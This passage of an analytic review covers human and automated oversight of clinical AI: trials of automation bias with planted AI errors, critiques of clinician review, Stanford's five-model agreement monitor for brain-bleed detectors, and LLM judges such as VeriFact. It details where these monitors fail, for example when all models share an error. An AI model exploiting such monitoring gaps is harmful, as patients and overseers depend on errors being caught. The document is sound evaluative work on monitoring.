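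Wrong diagnostic advice can also mislead doctors who have had training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

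Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

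The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the good advice that the second group didn't get. The trial can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have alone. It also can't show that the course was useless, since everyone took it.

An earlier experiment on mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

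| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had a correct suggestion in front of them for the scores in the middle column, so those scores don't show how they would have done alone. Experience seems to help a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

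### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The best result for human review comes from Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They built a mock intensive care ward in London with a mannequin patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician chose a dose of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation presented as coming from an AI system. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with an extreme overdose or underdose. The researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommended treatment if the system were about to give it automatically.

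The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Unsafe recommendation | Safe recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 63 | 44 |
| Physician would let it go ahead | 13 | 108 |

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92%, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the treatment. Counting them is reasonable if a senior colleague is available and agrees that the dose is dangerous.

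These physicians had several advantages over a doctor on a busy ward. They had chosen their own doses before they saw the recommendation, so they could compare the two. They were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. The unsafe doses were also extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that when the researchers tried the cases on other doctors, 93% of those doctors' judgements agreed with the safe and unsafe labels.

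Even so, the physicians didn't investigate much. The 19 whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the system's explanations or go back to the chart and the patient's monitor to see what might be wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose mainly by how much it differed from their own. For half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse then argued for letting the treatment go ahead, and two junior physicians who had stopped it changed their minds.

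The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations (right-hand column). If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and these rates stayed the same, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the ideal dose for each patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. But if the system's doses were better on average, overruling them often would cancel some of the benefit.

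The experiments therefore imply very different standards for a monitor. Suppose clinicians correct 90% of the errors a monitor flags. In the message study, where physicians caught about a third of the errors, a monitor would have to flag only 37% of them to do better. In the intensive care study, it would have to flag more than 92%.

### Attention when errors are rare

Real tools should be wrong less often than the ones in these experiments. The researchers planted errors in about a fifth of the message drafts, three in ten of the later mammogram suggestions, a third of the doses and half of the cases given to the misled group in Pakistan. A clinician who encounters errors that often has good reason to keep looking. If a tool is wrong once in 200 outputs and a doctor reviews 40 a day, the doctor will encounter about one error a week.

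People tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when the systems are highly reliable, a tendency AHRQ describes as automation complacency. If errors are rare, clinicians may become less vigilant over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Time pressure and heavy workloads also make automation bias worse, and hospitals often buy AI tools because their staff are overworked.

An experiment outside medicine supports the worry about reliable tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applicants' CVs with AI help. Recruiters given the better AI read the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. Clinicians may care more about a patient than recruiters do about a CV, and participants in a simulation may care less than they would about a real patient. Even so, I wouldn't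 assume that doctors check a reliable tool carefully.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, offers some reassurance that specialists weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. Researchers who tried to tell from the clinical notes alone which doctors had received the chatbot's help did hardly better than chance, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But the trial didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught, and the notes would look much the same if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot.

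### Three critiques of the clinician in the loop

Several medical writers have concluded that clinician review is a poor safeguard, some before most of these results appeared and others since. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (*JAMA*, 2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argue that health systems shouldn't depend on clinicians' vigilance to make AI safe, because people make mistakes and their vigilance is unreliable. They propose designing AI tools and work processes that support vigilance, which is different from replacing the clinician's review with a machine's.

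*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who finds a thyroid nodule on ultrasound that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient comes to harm and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

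The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes clinicians can reliably correct the errors of complex software while looking after patients, when they are already short of time and attention. In their view, this approach moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

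Their thyroid case is a good argument against relying on the clinician, but a weaker one for monitors. The endocrinologist has noticed the possible error, but overriding the tool takes more work and carries more personal risk than agreeing with it. A monitor that also classified the nodule as harmless could usefully support the doctor. If the monitor agreed with the tool, the doctor would have to override both, perhaps correctly. A hospital could help more directly by making it as easy to record a reason for overriding the tool as for following it.

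Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, make a broader case in the *Lancet*. They give three reasons why human review fails:

- AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that reviewers of single cases can't contain.
- Harm to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group can escape a system that assumes a single, neutral reviewer.
- Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. In poorer countries, where each clinician may have a very large number of patients, a system that needs a person to be continuously available is unrealistic and may even add to the risk.

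A doctor who sees two older women from a particular ethnic minority a year, for example, is very unlikely to notice that a tool works badly for that group. Software that compares results across thousands of patients might detect the problem. Instead of proposing more software, Abulibdeh and colleagues want clinicians to treat AI as one voice in a discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and institutions to take on more of the liability.

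All three articles are expert arguments, and none contains new measurements of how many errors clinicians miss. They are most useful for explaining why review might fail even when the clinician is conscientious and well informed.

### The case for less human review

Some writers think human review can be harmful as well as inadequate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August essay in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They predict that AI working alone could be ready for some real clinical tasks by 2030, and that people who step in to correct it would probably make its results worse. One reason they give is that people tend to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Another is that doctors who rely on AI may gradually lose their own skills.

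Their main statistical support is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that the effect depended on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54.

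Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but again fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

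Neither meta-analysis shows whether a particular hospital should stop reviewing a particular tool's output. Sumant Ranji, a doctor who replied to the *JAMA* essay, says that much of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulated patients and separate tasks such as choosing a test. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to treatment failure, the main outcome. Two of the essay's authors also have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

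The American Medical Association takes the opposite view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He doubted that a patient with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. That may well be true, but a patient's preference for a doctor doesn't show that the doctor will catch the software's mistakes.

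If Emanuel and his co-authors are right, selective review would give clinicians fewer chances to spoil sound outputs, because they would leave most of them alone. A count of missed errors doesn't include this advantage. *AutoAnalysis* offers a little support for it, because people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The researchers describe that finding as exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed from the others in other ways.

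### Better conditions for reviewers

The strongest reply to the first premise is that clinicians often miss errors because of the conditions in which they work. In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) list four things that a reviewer needs: an understanding of the system, enough time to judge its output, the authority to disagree with it, and a practical way to step in. They want hospitals to provide for all four from the time they buy a tool until they retire it.

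A missing condition could keep a good clinician from catching or correcting an AI tool's mistakes. A doctor who doesn't know that a drafting tool has no access to recent test results won't know to check them. Another knows this but has only 20 seconds to review each draft. The endocrinologist has the knowledge and perhaps the time, but would face consequences for using the authority to disagree. A nurse who spots a dangerous dose can't do much if only the IT department can stop the pump's software.

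Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. They would divide the work among people with different jobs instead of leaving it all to one person. For a tool that detects brain bleeds, a radiologist would correct individual readings, a senior radiologist would audit them, and a safety officer would watch for drift. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that a hospital should specify who reviews an output, when, with what information, and with what power to reverse a decision.

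The intensive care study fits this view. Its physicians had time, expertise and the power to stop the treatment, and they could often ask a senior colleague. They caught most of the dangerous doses, while the physicians in the message study caught far fewer errors. The comparison isn't a fair test, because an extreme dose is easier to notice than a mistake in a fluent paragraph. A fair test would give two groups of doctors the same faulty drafts, with 30 seconds per draft for one group and three minutes for the other.

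The evidence on knowledge is less encouraging. Very experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions, and a 20-hour course didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* argues that continual training in digital skills adds to doctors' workload and creates a false sense of security, because they still won't be software specialists.

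Human review takes a lot of time. The intensive care researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient, including the examination and the physician's own choice of dose. At that rate, reviewing 100 outputs would take nearly 12 hours. A hospital might accept this for a few dangerous decisions, but no hospital could do it for every message and note, and a tool that needed so much checking would not save anyone work.

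Better conditions and automated checks can also be combined. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the automated check.

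Selective review also needs the four conditions, since a person still has to decide what to do about each alarm. The monitor helps mainly by saving time. Suppose a doctor has 50 minutes to review 100 drafts, or 30 seconds each. If a monitor flags ten of them, the doctor can spend five minutes on each. That helps only with errors in those ten drafts, and only if the hospital doesn't use the saved time to give the doctor another 100.

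## Monitoring by agreement: five models that repeat the task

The second premise of the argument for monitors is that they can detect a useful share of an AI tool's errors. One way to build a monitor is to give other models the same task and check whether their answers match the tool's. Researchers in Stanford University's radiology department have tried this with software that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). This preprint gives the detailed counts, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the final version in October 2025.

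### Why a hospital can't look inside the product

A hospital that buys a brain-bleed detector usually can't see how it reaches its answers. The FDA-cleared product that the Stanford team monitored gives a yes or no for each scan and points out the suspicious slices. Its maker discloses neither how the product works nor what data it was trained on.

Engineers have several ways to estimate how uncertain a model's answer is. They can run the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and see whether the answer changes, or train slightly different copies of it and compare their answers. These methods require the model's training data, internal weights or intermediate calculations, which vendors rarely share.

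Not all products give a probability with each answer, and those probabilities may be inaccurate. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) reports a test of four detectors on 436 emergency scans in Seoul, 12% of which showed a bleed. One detector gave no probability. Another ranked the scans very well, with an AUROC above 0.95 for every type of bleed, but its probabilities were so far off that predicting a 12% risk for every patient would have produced a smaller average squared error.

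Public documents don't supply the missing information. Nearly half of the FDA's decision summaries for radiology AI omit the study design or sample size, according to a review cited in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites another review, which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

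*RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, by Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025), points out that most customers therefore depend on the vendor to measure performance. Some vendors now offer this as a product. *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes software that tracks how Lunit's own mammogram readers perform over time. Such trends can't show a radiologist which of today's mammograms the AI has misread.

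### From five answers to a confidence level

The EMM needs only the scan and the primary model's answer. Fang and colleagues trained five neural networks of different designs to detect brain bleeds, using 18,370 head scans from a 2019 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. About 41% of those scans showed a bleed.

Each new scan goes to the primary model and the five monitoring models at the same time. Each of the five gives its own yes-or-no answer, and the software counts how many match the primary model's. Agreement can therefore be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The software converts this percentage into a confidence level, which the radiologist sees as green, yellow or red, according to Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*.

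| Signal | Primary model found a bleed | Primary model found no bleed | What the radiologist should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: increased confidence | All 5 agree | All 5 agree | Rely on the answer more than usual |
| Yellow: similar confidence | 3 or 4 agree | 1 to 4 agree | Treat the answer as usual |
| Red: decreased confidence | 0 to 2 agree | None agree | Consider disregarding the answer and read the scan in the conventional way |

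The rule for red is much stricter when the primary model has found no bleed. Suppose the primary model finds no bleed on a scan, but four of the five monitoring models find one. The signal is yellow, so the radiologist gets no special warning. A looser rule would catch more missed bleeds but cause many more false alarms.

### How many errors the monitor found

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 past scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a bleed.

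| | Primary model right | Primary model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The primary model was wrong on about 9% of the scans where all five models agreed with it and 35% of the other scans. The researchers found that the scans with full agreement and a correct answer mostly showed an obvious bleed or a clearly normal brain. The models typically agreed only partially on subtle bleeds and on things that look like blood on a scan, such as calcium deposits and tumours.

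But all five models agreed with 138 of the primary model's 592 errors, or 23%. A radiologist would have seen a green signal on each of these scans. Most showed either an extremely subtle bleed or something that closely resembled one. The reasons different models share such mistakes are important to the argument's third premise.

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes these failures as a small minority, 4% of cases. That percentage is out of all scans, the large majority of which the primary model got right. Because a monitor is meant to find errors, a better measure is the failures as a share of the primary model's errors.

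At least one model disagreed on the other 77% of scans, but these shouldn't all be counted as caught, because one disagreeing model produces only a yellow signal. Far fewer scans produced a red signal.

The primary model in this test missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of 60%, and wrongly reported a bleed on 60 of the 1,604 other scans, a specificity of 96%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts the average sensitivity of FDA-cleared tools at 90.7%. It isn't clear why this one did so much worse at Stanford. Its additional mistakes gave the monitor more to find. The team also monitored an open-source detector with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, and reported similar results.

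### Gains and false alarms at different prevalences

The researchers then resampled their scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed. They assumed that radiologists would look again at every scan with a red signal and always get it right. They counted a red signal as a false alarm if the primary model had read the scan correctly.

| | 30% have a bleed | 15% have a bleed | 5% have a bleed |
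|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary model found a bleed** | | | |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 4.7% | 11% | 38% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| **Primary model found no bleed** | | | |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.41% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the primary model's accuracy for that type of answer. When 5% of patients have a bleed, about 46% of the model's positive answers are right. Correcting the errors that got a red signal would raise this to about 63%, a relative gain of 38%.

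These percentages are hard to weigh against each other. The gain is a proportion of the accuracy for one type of answer, whereas the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. At 30% prevalence, 4.7% against 0.89% looks like five benefits for every false alarm, but the underlying numbers are nearly equal. The preprint's figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 scans:

| | 30% have a bleed | 15% have a bleed | 5% have a bleed |
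|---|---|---|---|
| False positives from the primary model | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| False positives with a red signal | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Correct positives with a red signal (false alarms) | 9 | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Bleeds the primary model missed | 121 | 61 | 20 |
| Missed bleeds with a red signal | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Correct negatives with a red signal (false alarms) | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In all three columns, the monitor gives a red signal for roughly a third of the false positives and a fifth of the missed bleeds, but the number of errors changes. When bleeds are rare, more than half of the primary model's positive answers are wrong, so a warning about one of them is usually justified. Its negative answers are then right about 98% of the time, so most warnings about them are false alarms.

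Among 8,935 scans, Fang and colleagues found bleeds in 35% of inpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. An emergency department like Stanford's should therefore expect results close to those in the right-hand column. Stanford Medicine's summary instead associates the better results for negative answers with emergency departments.

Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) write in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that when prevalence is low, false alarms about negative answers often outweigh the improvement. Whether they do depends on how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to look at a scan twice. In the right-hand column, radiologists would look more carefully at 18 scans that the primary model had passed as clear, and 4 of those scans would show a bleed. Many radiologists would probably accept that amount of extra work.

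The benefit to patients may be much smaller than these numbers suggest, though, because a radiologist has to read all 18 scans anyway and might find the bleeds without a warning. Fang and colleagues compared the monitored primary model with the same model alone, not with a radiologist who was already using it, so their results can't show how many bleeds the radiologist would have missed without the warnings.

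A hospital could change the rule so that any disagreement with a negative answer triggered a red warning. At 5% prevalence, the monitor would then catch about 16 of the 20 missed bleeds instead of 4, but it would also raise around 410 false alarms per 1,000 scans instead of 14. Clinicians are unlikely to keep paying attention to a warning that appears on more than four in ten scans.

Green signals need as much care. When 30% of patients have a bleed, about one in 15 negative answers with a green signal misses a bleed. At 5% prevalence, about one in 110 does. Both rates are less than half the rate for negative answers overall, so the signal is informative, but a hospital could not safely let radiologists skip these scans.

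### What the monitor costs and where it is weak

The main drawback is the need for labelled data. Somebody has to collect scans for each new task and establish which ones show the disease. The competition had already done this for brain bleeds, but a hospital that wanted to monitor a detector of spinal fractures might have to do it all itself.

The method may need fewer than 18,370 training scans. In the preprint, performance levelled off after about 10,000, but Carey reports that the published version found nearly optimal results with 4,592. When only 5% of patients had a bleed, smaller models trained on 918 scans also did well. Fang and colleagues suspect that the larger models had adapted too closely to the training data, in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. They found little reason to use more than four or five models.

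Language models can now extract labels from old radiology reports, which should make the data cheaper, though any mistakes will pass into the monitor's training. The computing cost seems manageable for a large hospital, since the Stanford team trained its models on one server with four graphics processors.

The monitor also works better for some patients than for others. The policy brief reports differences by sex, age and race, probably because some groups were scarce in the training data or differed from the patients in the test. The same groups may be scarce in a vendor's data. If both the primary model and the monitor are less accurate for very old patients, for example, a green signal should reassure a radiologist less when the patient is 95.

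Agreement depends partly on factors that have little to do with disease. In a closer analysis of 281 scans, the strongest influence on agreement for scans that showed a bleed was its size. For scans without a bleed, the main influences were brain volume, the patient's age and how far the head was rotated in the image. A department that positions patients differently could therefore see different levels of agreement even if its primary model was no less accurate.

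All the testing was retrospective, so no radiologist saw a signal while reading a scan. The assumption that radiologists always correct the errors they are warned about is optimistic, because clinicians in the earlier experiments often failed to correct faulty output. The researchers also appear to have set the red, yellow and green thresholds using the same scans they used to evaluate them, which usually makes results look somewhat better than they would be on other scans.

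Results will also depend on the primary model. Suppose a hospital's detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it misses only 5 bleeds per 1,000 scans when prevalence is 5%. If the monitor again catches a fifth of them and raises 14 false alarms, that is 14 false alarms for each missed bleed it finds. The missed bleeds may also be harder to detect, since a better primary model would have found the easier ones.

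Fang and colleagues suggest a second use that avoids some of these difficulties. A hospital could chart the level of agreement from week to week, without needing the ground truth, and investigate if it shifts. As with other drift alarms, a shift wouldn't show what caused it, and a fault that affected all six models in the same way might go undetected.

### Why not replace the primary model?

If five models can detect brain bleeds, a hospital might reasonably ask why it should keep paying for the commercial one.

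The results suggest that neither the primary model nor the majority of the five models is consistently better. When the primary model finds a bleed, a red signal means that most of the five disagree. At 30% prevalence, letting that majority automatically overrule the primary model would correct 8 errors per 1,000 scans and introduce 9. At 5% prevalence, it would correct 11 and introduce 1.

Negative answers show the opposite pattern. Replacing the primary model's negative answer whenever all five models found a bleed would correct 23 errors and introduce 11 at 30% prevalence, but correct 4 and introduce 14 at 5%. A radiologist who looks at the disputed scans could correct the errors without introducing new ones, so the disagreement is more useful as a warning than as a replacement answer.

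Research models look slightly better than commercial ones in the published literature. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 95.5% for algorithms without FDA clearance and 90.7% for those with it, with almost identical specificity. But the two groups were tested on different scans. All the cleared tools in the review were tested on private hospital data, while most of the studies that used public data used scans from the same 2019 competition that supplied the EMM's training data. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which group would do better at a particular hospital.

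There are also legal obstacles. Unlike the commercial product, the five models don't have FDA clearance, and a commercial monitor might need it because it also analyses medical images. The licence for the competition data allows only academic and non-commercial use, so a company couldn't simply sell these models.

It is disputed whether some newer systems count as medical devices. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation* reports that Mosaic has asked the FDA to clarify when vision language models, which process both images and text, qualify. Mosaic argues that a model designed and marketed for diagnosis is a device even if the buyer adjusts it before use.

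Replacing the primary model wouldn't remove the need for a monitor, either, because the new model would also make mistakes and the hospital would have nothing to compare it with. Combining all six models into one detector makes more sense. Their pooled answer might well be more accurate than any single model's, and disagreement among them would still indicate doubt. A vendor could, and perhaps should, build this into its product. Until then, a hospital can add a separate monitor without the vendor's help.

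### Other monitors for closed products

The Stanford lab has since tested a monitor that doesn't require structured labels for training. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes the work, which Camila Gonzalez presented at a radiology conference in December 2025. The team trained a model on the hospital's own scans and written reports. The model converts each scan into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far these are from the numbers for scans in which the vendor's software correctly found no bleed. If a new scan's numbers are unusually far from those, the scan may contain a bleed that the software missed.

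The vendor's software had missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%. The monitor raised sensitivity to 75% at one threshold and 81% at another, so it recovered about 30% to 50% of the missed bleeds. That is better than the fifth that the five-model monitor caught. But Carey describes the increase in false positives as moderate without giving a number, so a hospital can't tell which monitor would waste less of its radiologists' time.

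Agreement can also be informative for general-purpose models. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses that GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed on were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset but only 77.6% on another. Both models are old, but the gap is a good reason to measure locally how often agreed diagnoses are right.

Repeated answers from a single model can help too, as with semantic entropy. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a model on images of bowel tissue, using five versions of each query. The consistency of the model's answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did.

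No prospective test of the five-model monitor seems to have appeared yet. One may come from the Stanford lab's research partnership with Radiology Partners, a large American practice. According to Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Radiology AI Development and Evaluation Lab Announces Strategic Partnership*, the two will develop methods for continuous monitoring, drawing on the practice's experience with AI across the country.

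Another approach is to compare the primary model's answers with radiologists' reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) considered it too expensive to run several image-reading models as a check. They instead had nine language models read the conclusions of radiologists' reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. If a report mentioned a bleed that the commercial detector had not found, the system could count a probable miss.

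This approach needs no labelled scans. However, the count arrives after the radiologist has finished, so it can reveal drift but can't warn anyone about the current patient. The reports were also an imperfect reference. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of them, mostly cases where the detector and the language models disagreed, and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. The language models often mistook bleeding in the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. The radiologists who wrote the reports had also seen the detector's answers, which may have influenced them.

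The detector's measured performance depended partly on which language models supplied the reference answers. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.52 with GPT-4o alone and 0.57 with all nine models. A hospital that changed its language model could therefore mistake the resulting change in score for drift in the detector.

Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, did something similar on a much larger scale, with 332,809 scans from 37 practices that used Aidoc's detector. Flanders and colleagues say that ChatGPT identified bleeds in the reports very accurately, and that a manual review of 200 cases found only one it had missed. But all 200 came from scans that Aidoc flagged, so the review doesn't show how well ChatGPT recognises bleeds that Aidoc missed.

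## Monitoring by reading: language models that check notes and conversations

A monitor can count how many models agree on whether a CT scan shows a bleed. But two good doctors will write different notes about the same visit, so a monitor that compared the wording would flag almost every note. Developers therefore use an LLM judge, a large language model that reads another AI system's output and grades it.

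### How an LLM judge works

The simplest language-model judge gets the whole note, the transcript or patient record, and one question, such as whether the note contains any errors. More careful designs check the note in steps. For example, the AI scribe's note said "continue metoprolol 50 mg twice daily", but the patient's record lists 25 mg.

1. Split the text into claims. The sentence becomes "the patient takes metoprolol", "the dose is 50 mg" and "she takes it twice a day".
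2. Retrieve evidence. The software searches the record for the passages most relevant to each claim, which here should include her medication list.
3. Grade each claim. The model compares the claim with those passages and labels it as supported, not supported or not mentioned.
4. Combine the grades into a score for the whole note, or a decision to raise an alarm.

The judge should label the dose as unsupported. But if the first step drops the dose, or the search returns an old letter that mentions 50 mg, even an excellent model will miss the error.

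The last step looks trivial, yet much of the monitor's usefulness depends on it. Suppose a note contains 40 claims and one of them is dangerously wrong. A score that averages the grades will be 97.5%, which looks excellent. A monitor that raises an alarm over any unsupported claim will catch the error, but its false alarms add up. If the judge wrongly rejects a share f of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a faultless note with n claims is:

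1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of accurate claims, and these errors are independent, a note with 40 accurate claims has a 55% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The developer could limit alarms to claims about doses, allergies and changes of treatment. If the note has five of those, the chance falls to about 10%.

### VeriFact

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe VeriFact, a system that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record. They took the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital, from 2001 to 2012, and had a language model summarise each patient's stay. VeriFact split the summaries into statements, retrieved up to 50 facts from the record for each statement, and graded the statement against them.

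VeriFact found support for 27 of the 30 claims in one summary, about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. According to the summary, doctors had intubated him because his septic shock was getting worse, but according to the nurses' notes, they had done it for a procedure. The other two claims involved vomiting and cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The retrieved notes didn't mention vomiting, and they described extensive heart problems without naming cardiomyopathy. A doctor would probably correct the reason for the intubation and might reasonably leave the other two claims as they were.

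To get reference answers, the researchers had three clinicians label each statement and took the majority view, with further clinicians settling the cases where all three differed. They did the same for summaries that the hospital's doctors had originally written. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), contains 13,070 statements. The preprint puts the first round of labelling at 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. These are the preprint's results for the AI-written summaries:

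| | Single claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' agreement with one another | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus | 88.8% | 92.7% |

VeriFact seems about as good as a clinician at checking facts. Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician's ability, but they compare the 92.7% with the 88.5%, which come from different columns. The rows aren't directly comparable either, because it is easier to agree with a consensus than with another individual. Suppose each clinician labels 94% of claims correctly and makes mistakes independently. Any two will agree about 89% of the time. The majority of three will be right about 99% of the time, so a fourth clinician of the same ability would agree with that majority on about 93% of claims. VeriFact's 88.8% would then be somewhat worse than a typical clinician's result. The same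 calculation for whole sentences gives about 90%, so VeriFact would be somewhat better there. These estimates are rough because real clinicians' mistakes aren't independent.

VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If a note wrongly lists a penicillin allergy and staff have copied it forward for years, the judge will find many notes that support the error. If a new patient has a short record, it won't address many of the statements being checked. Splitting the text into statements can also create errors. One summary listed several tests and several negative findings in the same sentence, and the software produced a claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes.

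The system did worse on the summaries written by the hospital's own doctors, who knew things that the available notes didn't contain. Even when the researchers counted "not supported" and "not addressed" as the same answer, agreement on single claims was only about 79%. An AI scribe's note is hard to check for the same reason. Much of it is new information from the visit, so a monitor for scribes needs the transcript as well as the record.

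### When the experts disagree

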